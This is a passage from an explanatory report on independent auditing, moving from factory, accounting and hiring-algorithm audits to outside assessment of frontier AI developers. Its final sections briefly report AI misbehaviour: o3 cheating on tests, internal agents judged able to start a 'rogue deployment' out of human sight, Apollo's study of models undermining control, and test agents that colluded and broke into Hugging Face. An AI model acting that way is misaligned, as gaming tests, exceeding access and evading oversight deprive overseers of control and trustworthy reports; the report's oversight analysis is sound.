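The brands' contract with the unions has nevertheless grown. The International Accord (2026) announced in September that 300 brands had signed, the most ever, covering over 2,000 factories and 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. A few have refused, and IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* names Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP. Brands seem to need much less pressure to join an existing programme than to found one.

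### Better Work and the Fair Food Program

Better Work relies more on advice. Its staff inspect a clothing factory without warning, then return as advisers to help managers and workers fix what they found. This helps managers who do not know how to comply, but it also means that one organisation both advises the factory and grades it. The programme began in 2001 in Cambodia, where the government requires exporters to take part. Since 2014 it has published which factories there break the most important rules. Raymond Robertson's study *Lights On* found that compliance rose after publication began. Cambodia also had large wage protests that year, so publication may not explain all of the rise.

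The Fair Food Program starts from workers' complaints. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, persuaded companies such as McDonald's and Walmart to sign binding agreements to pay slightly more for tomatoes and to stop buying from any grower the programme suspends. Workers can call a hotline at any hour, and investigators follow up. Complaints can expose abuses such as harassment and forced labour, which leave little for a visiting auditor to see, and growers can't prepare for them because they can come on any day of the season.

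According to the programme's records, many complaints were resolved and the worst abuses declined sharply. However, the programme keeps these records itself, and growers of over 90% of Florida's tomatoes take part, so the state has few uncovered farms for comparison.

### Inspecting the auditors

Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but inspectors now check the auditors' work. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff review the working papers from some of a firm's audits and publish the serious failings, which can also lead to fines. Listed companies fund most of this through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

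DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left did worse audits on average than those that stayed. After changing auditors, their former clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might go out of business, which suggests that the new auditors were less willing to please their clients. The law changed many other things at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the inspections.

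Some governments refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in America, which allowed researchers to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, but this is how auditors would behave if they feared a backcheck.

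China was the largest holdout. When it gave the board full access in 2022, inspectors reviewed eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong and found serious failings in seven. Across all firms, the board found such failings in about 40% of the audits it reviewed that year. Eight audits is a small sample, and inspectors choose risky ones, so neither figure describes the average audit. Even so, 40% is high after two decades of inspections.

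Advance notice could undermine the board's inspections, just as it could undermine factory audits. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after its American staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and altered some of the paperwork before the inspectors arrived.

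## Audits of algorithms, platforms and software companies so far

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial software, specifically the tools employers use to screen job applicants. Researchers have collected the published audit reports, and the state's auditors have checked how the city enforced the law, but nobody has tested these audits with an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

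### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have the tools audited every year, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tools. The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. It is calculated for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. American enforcement agencies generally follow a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

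Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audit also covers only race and sex, so it could find no problem with a tool that rejects most disabled or older applicants.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which here is the women's share divided by the men's, is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is 3% and men's is 7%, a ratio of 0.43. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, criticises the audits for relying on measures that don't match how employers use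 the tools.

### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The true share among similar employers may be even lower, because the researchers' list included employers they already knew had posted a report. But the students probably missed some reports. The researchers learned of two more when employers replied to their emails, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

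The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law therefore applies to an employer that relies mainly on the software's score, but not to one that uses the same software and gives a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

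Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. This makes compliance harder to check than in a factory audit, where the inspector knows that the factory exists.

### Why good results are more likely to appear

An employer that has paid for an audit and dislikes the result may save money by not publishing it. The fine for each violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the chance of a fine is 1%, the expected fine for one violation is at most about $5,500 a year. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to applicants who sue or to the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a good result runs much less risk by publishing it.

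The lawsuits are a real threat. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools had rejected him for over 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. The case was still before a federal judge in June 2026 (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The judge had already ruled that federal discrimination law can apply to Workday as it does to an employer, but the ruling doesn't protect the employers who use its software.

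This biases the public record even if every auditor is honest. In Gujarat, auditors distorted their reports, whereas here the employer can choose not to publish an accurate one. Suppose 50 employers have good ratios and 50 have bad ones. If ten of the good results and one of the bad ones appear online, a reader will think that about 90% of the tools are fine.

Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct audit reports among those employers had posted, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8 for some group. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios, though it may have just stopped using the tool in New York. The auditors' remarks are evidence that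 some employers withhold audits, but because they are impressions rather than counts, they don't show how often this happens.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent over a year looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had posted an audit.

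At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 reports in the earlier study had about 30 each, and if low ratios were scattered among them at random, a rate of nine in 386 would put at least one in about half the reports. So employers evidently publish some unflattering figures. But a single low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is biased, because the ratio for a group of 20 applicants can easily fall below 0.8 by chance.

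The larger problem is that 83% of the audits left some applicants out of the ratios because the auditor did not know their race or sex. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the white applicants, for a ratio of 1. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.67. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.33.

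Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still an upper limit on the error.

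The law also lets auditors use data from other employers that use the same tool. This helps employers with few applicants, but it also lets a company post an audit with little or no information about its own hiring. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. Shared data could be an innocent explanation, but someone who read only one company's report would not know that the numbers might describe another company's applicants.

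Auditors can use test data when there isn't enough real data, and about 16% of the reports used it. An audit done this way can follow the rules without revealing anything about the tool. One set of test data used scores from a random-number function, and another produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

A plainer mistake was that 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because the auditor divides by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor's reports stated whether the tool had "passed" various standards, sometimes when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool on any standard.

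### Averages that hide discrimination

Pooling results across jobs can conceal bias even when the data are complete. Suppose a vendor's software selects 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group has as many applicants for warehouse jobs as for finance jobs, the software selects 60% of each group overall, for an impact ratio of 1. Within each type of job, however, the group selected less often has an impact ratio of 0.71.

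Something like this happened at pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. The company gave researchers records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022, and agreed not to edit or veto their work. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, is comfortably above the threshold and agrees with the company's own earlier analysis.

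The researchers then examined each position separately, excluding those where too few applicants had given their race. At 10.6% of positions (17.6% without correcting for the number of positions tested), the software disadvantaged Black applicants enough to fail the four-fifths rule, and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed.

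An earlier study, which pymetrics funded, had inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it built them to avoid such disparities. Both findings could be true, because a model can stay within a disparity limit on its training data but exceed it with real applicants. The seven were also a small fraction of the hundreds of models the company used.

About 60% of applicants had not given their race, and a low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Still, this is the closest thing to a backcheck that hiring algorithms have had. It shows that an auditor could do every calculation correctly and still miss a problem by averaging over too many jobs. American guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's guidance on bias audits doesn't address the difference between doing that and averaging across jobs.

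### One problem or seventeen

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

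The 17 are potential violations that have not been tested in court, and they do not necessarily represent 17 different companies. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The gap is still hard to explain by a difference in strictness alone, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had complied.

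The 32 companies also came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department therefore checked only employers that had posted something, and left out the rest, where the worst problems may be.

For them the department relied on complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them can't complain about it, and those who did know had trouble getting through. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's information line to test it, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so gains from strict enforcement.)

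In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time had warned the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, added that it had not received a significant number of complaints, but that is weak reassurance if most of the calls are misrouted.

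The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violators no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers not to assume they are safe because enforcement has been light, since the city could tighten it quickly.

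New York City may be starting to enforce its audit law more actively. Sam Levine took over as commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in 2026, with more money and staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. A higher chance of getting caught would raise the expected penalty for hiding a bad audit. Employers would also have more reason to argue that their tool falls outside the law, so the city would have to check how they use the software.

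### Whether hiring became fairer

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. No record exists of what the tools did before it, and Wright and colleagues argue that trends in the published ratios can't be interpreted because employers are free to decide whether the law covers them.

The law has put some employers off using the tools at all, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This change isn't obviously good, because human recruiters discriminate too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

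Other states have taken different approaches from New York's. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's law, due to take effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about the tools but doesn't require a bias audit. If someone sues, courts there may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. Testing for bias and fixing it could therefore help a Connecticut employer in court. In New York, the main legal effect of an audit with bad results is to create evidence against the employer that publishes it.

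### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook has had outside assessors for much longer. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement over claims that the company had misled users about privacy. The settlement required an independent assessor to examine Facebook's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough from February 2015 to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It later estimated that this could have affected up to 87 million people.

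PwC's favourable conclusion is partly defensible. The app had collected most of the data earlier, and by 2015 Facebook had closed the route apps used to gather information about a user's friends. An assessor could fairly have found the current controls better than before. But a privacy programme also has to deal with data that have already leaked, and the conclusion is much harder to defend on that point.

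When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the terms of the assessments. The assessor must now gather its own facts, sample and test, and may not rely mainly on what managers tell it. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, which reduces Facebook's influence over the assessor even though Facebook still pays. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor under the new terms had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called the FTC's accompanying demand for tighter restrictions a political stunt.

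The conclusion moved from favourable to critical, as one would expect from the Gujarat results. But this is only one company, and the scandal would probably have made any assessor more careful.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. The platform has to change auditors after ten years in a row with the same one.

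The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the European Commission's rules, a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. This prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a serious failure, but a negative opinion could reflect one missed deadline or a dozen dangerous faults, so the conclusions on each obligation matter more than the overall opinion.

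If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend corrections. The platform has a month to say what it will do or justify doing something else. It must also publish the audit report, although it can remove confidential material. This closes the loophole New York left, because a platform's size determines whether the law applies, and the platform can't withhold a bad audit.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. It is unclear whether they have made platforms safer, partly because the Commission also investigates platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that case in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports, so the audits could not have prompted it.

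### The allegations against Delve

Software companies often have to show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security controls. Getting one normally takes six to twelve months. Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, promised clients that its software would get them through SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar checks in days.

In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers alleged that the company invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms it used just approved them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The group had compared notes and obtained a leaked internal spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. The reports also shared a typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called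 the whistleblower a hacker*.

Delve's chief executive said the source was a hacker, not a whistleblower. Y Combinator, the investment programme that had backed Delve, reportedly asked the company to leave, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, and a class action followed. Neither the request to leave nor the lawsuit establishes that the reports were false.

Similar wording doesn't prove that the controls went untested either. SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard text, and small software companies that use the same cloud services and compliance software may well have much the same controls. A repeated typing error shows only that someone copied the text. The claim that conclusions existed before the auditor had seen any evidence is far more serious, since no honest audit could work that way.

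If the allegations are true, a careless company could get a report almost as easily as a careful one, as in the earlier example of the safety certificate. Customers would have had little chance of noticing the copying, because each normally saw one supplier's report and not the other 493. The duplicated bias audits in New York were hard to notice for the same reason. A central register that compared reports could catch such copying cheaply, but it would not catch a fabricated report written from scratch.

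IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also be legally liable. Some of the companies that bought the reports may have believed that a real auditor had checked their security.

### Who holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

AI management certificates are newer still. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024, the AI developer Anthropic followed in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for its Copilot assistant later that year. Smaller companies, such as the door-reader maker Suprema, have them too.

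Each company proposes the scope of its own certificate. Amazon's announcement named four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not cover Amazon's other uses of AI, such as in its warehouses or its shop. A narrow scope can be honest, and it makes sense to start with the products that customers ask about. But a buyer who knows only that "Amazon is certified" could assume the certificate covers far more than it does, as brands did with the social audits at Rana Plaza.

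The early certificates also predate ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, which ISO and the IEC published in July 2025. Until then, certification bodies could follow the general rules for auditing management systems, which have no specific requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI. Customers therefore had less reason to assume that two auditors would require the same expertise or spend similar amounts of time, though the audits were not necessarily poor.

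No published study appears to have compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones to see whether their AI systems cause less harm. The standard is only three years old, the first companies to seek certificates were probably among the better organised, and few companies publish the records of AI failures that a fair comparison would need.

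## How frontier AI developers are assessed by outsiders

An auditor can certify how a company manages AI without ever running its models. Only a few outside non-profits, companies and government institutes examine frontier models themselves. They used to work remotely, with whatever access the developer gave them. Since autumn 2026, two developers, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), have agreed to let some of them work inside the company.

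Methods for assessing AI are still unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the task "an open technical and policy challenge" and warns that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Testing from a distance

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms at that time. Outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviewed publications only for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract excerpts it released did not limit the reasons it could refuse approval. Its contracts treated the testers' own results on unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay all testers regardless of their results, though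 some declined payment.

Testers could also be short of time. METR, a non-profit that studies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), complained about this in 2025 after testing OpenAI's o3 model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to cheat on the tests, but thought more effort from testers would have brought out higher scores. A rushed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, even if it can reveal problems.

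*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the industry, most outside assessors had only public information and public products to work with. When a developer did share more, it usually did so under a private contract and could strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers therefore couldn't easily tell whether a bad result had been softened or withheld.

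The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the developer provides | Best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the developer's word and look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
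| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across all relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

A determined company could still fool an auditor at AAL-2, as PIP fooled TÜV Rheinland with false documents. Several of the 48 authors who proposed the levels also work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted them.

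### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them to verify the slowdown. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

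Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies and their employees, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, but Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

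METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

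Seeing the private documents gave outside reviewers more precise information than Anthropic had published. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate for that figure but would have been equally accurate for 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

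METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic seems to respond to criticism of its documents. METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. But rewriting a report is a much smaller burden than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence of how the company would treat a finding that threatened a release.

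### Depending on goodwill

An assessor that takes no fee can still have a reason to please the developer, because it needs access. In the earlier inequality, V would be the value of getting access again.

METR is unusually open about how developers can influence its assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and private information. Each company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR says that its need for good relationships affected the pilot's design and how readily it objected to redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant.

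The companies had no right to approve the final report. In it, METR judged that the agents the companies used internally could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR's dependence on the companies evidently didn't prevent it from publishing an unfavorable conclusion, but readers can't know how much that dependence softened the report.

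Working inside the company may add to the pressure on auditors. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. But he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. An auditor who talks to staff every day will probably learn more and grow more sympathetic to them.

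Anthropic has a different relationship with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is big enough to survive losing any one partner, but it could lose more than an evaluation fee if it upset Anthropic, much as New York's garages could lose repair work if they failed a customer's car. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

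### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. The programme it describes is considerably narrower than what Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of an outside assessment. Over six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment,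 although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that are only in internal use, so the public wouldn't learn from the report if one of those models behaved worst. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce has also promised to report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

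Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

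Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under a similar rule, a social auditor could report a worker's complaint about unpaid overtime only if the factory confirmed it or another source proved it. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing office rumours, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But the rule would make an employee's warning least useful when nobody had written the problem down.

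*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and read the models' attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. Advance notice should matter less here than in a factory audit, because OpenAI can't easily stage a training run that has already happened, though it could still leave records out.

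Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers debug and monitor training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to a third-party audit.

Critics told NPR that the assessors had too little contact with staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects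 to deepen its relationships with them.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but it needs a time limit, like the six weeks that the Bangladesh Accord's inspector had to publish a report. Without a limit, the company could use the delay to block publication.

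### Governments and the EU code

Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, don't depend on a developer's fees. The institute tests some models before release, but it relies on developers to share them voluntarily.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department also used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

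No private assessor has comparable power. But The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government bases such decisions on test results or whether it treats similar models alike.

The European Union takes a more formal approach through the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the riskiest models, in addition to evaluating those models themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal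 while qualified evaluators remain scarce.

Developers choose these evaluators themselves and explain the choice to the Commission's AI Office, which also gets the evaluators' reports. The public may see only a summary. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, rather than rely on those the developer chose.

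### State laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices but makes them disclose what they do. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way for governments to gather evidence and check companies' claims, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring a yearly third-party audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the bill also has rules on access to the audit results, how long they must be kept and how they are published. The developer has to write and follow its own plan for catastrophic risks. If the auditor only checks whether the developer follows that plan, the audit will resemble management-system certification, and a developer with an undemanding plan could pass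 easily.

California has passed two more laws to regulate AI auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together groups that will write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 bans unregistered people and firms from selling AI audits. Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing system. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects reputation to help keep auditors honest and points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But TÜV SÜD said the Brumadinho disaster had not affected its orders.

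Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a White House accord on AI. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

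The pledges are voluntary. The White House's list sets no date for finishing an audit and does not specify what the auditor may see, who approves the choice of auditor, or whether anyone will publish the results. A company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring a lenient auditor for a narrow job. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible.

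| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Access and notice | Who controls publication | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Employee-like access on site | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Varies; METR and Transluce take no fee | Scope agreed in advance | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays | OpenAI decides, though Transluce can go to a board committee |
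| US government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | The government | The government may press for limits or a withdrawal |
| UK government testing | The developer agrees to share its model | Taxpayers | Voluntary, some before release | The institute, within its agreements | The developer decides |
| EU code | The developer | Presumably the developer | Part of assessing the riskiest models | Reports go to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public | The Commission can investigate and fine |
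| Illinois audits | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Every year | The law sets publication rules | No track record yet |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Not specified | Not specified | A board committee may review compliance |

### What METR found among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an investigation of the agents' conduct in August. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR found that they had collaborated. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

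Someone who looked only at the agents' scores, or read one agent's record at a time, could easily have missed the cooperation. The motive matters for preventing a repeat, since locking away the answers may not deter agents that are trying to learn how the scoring works.

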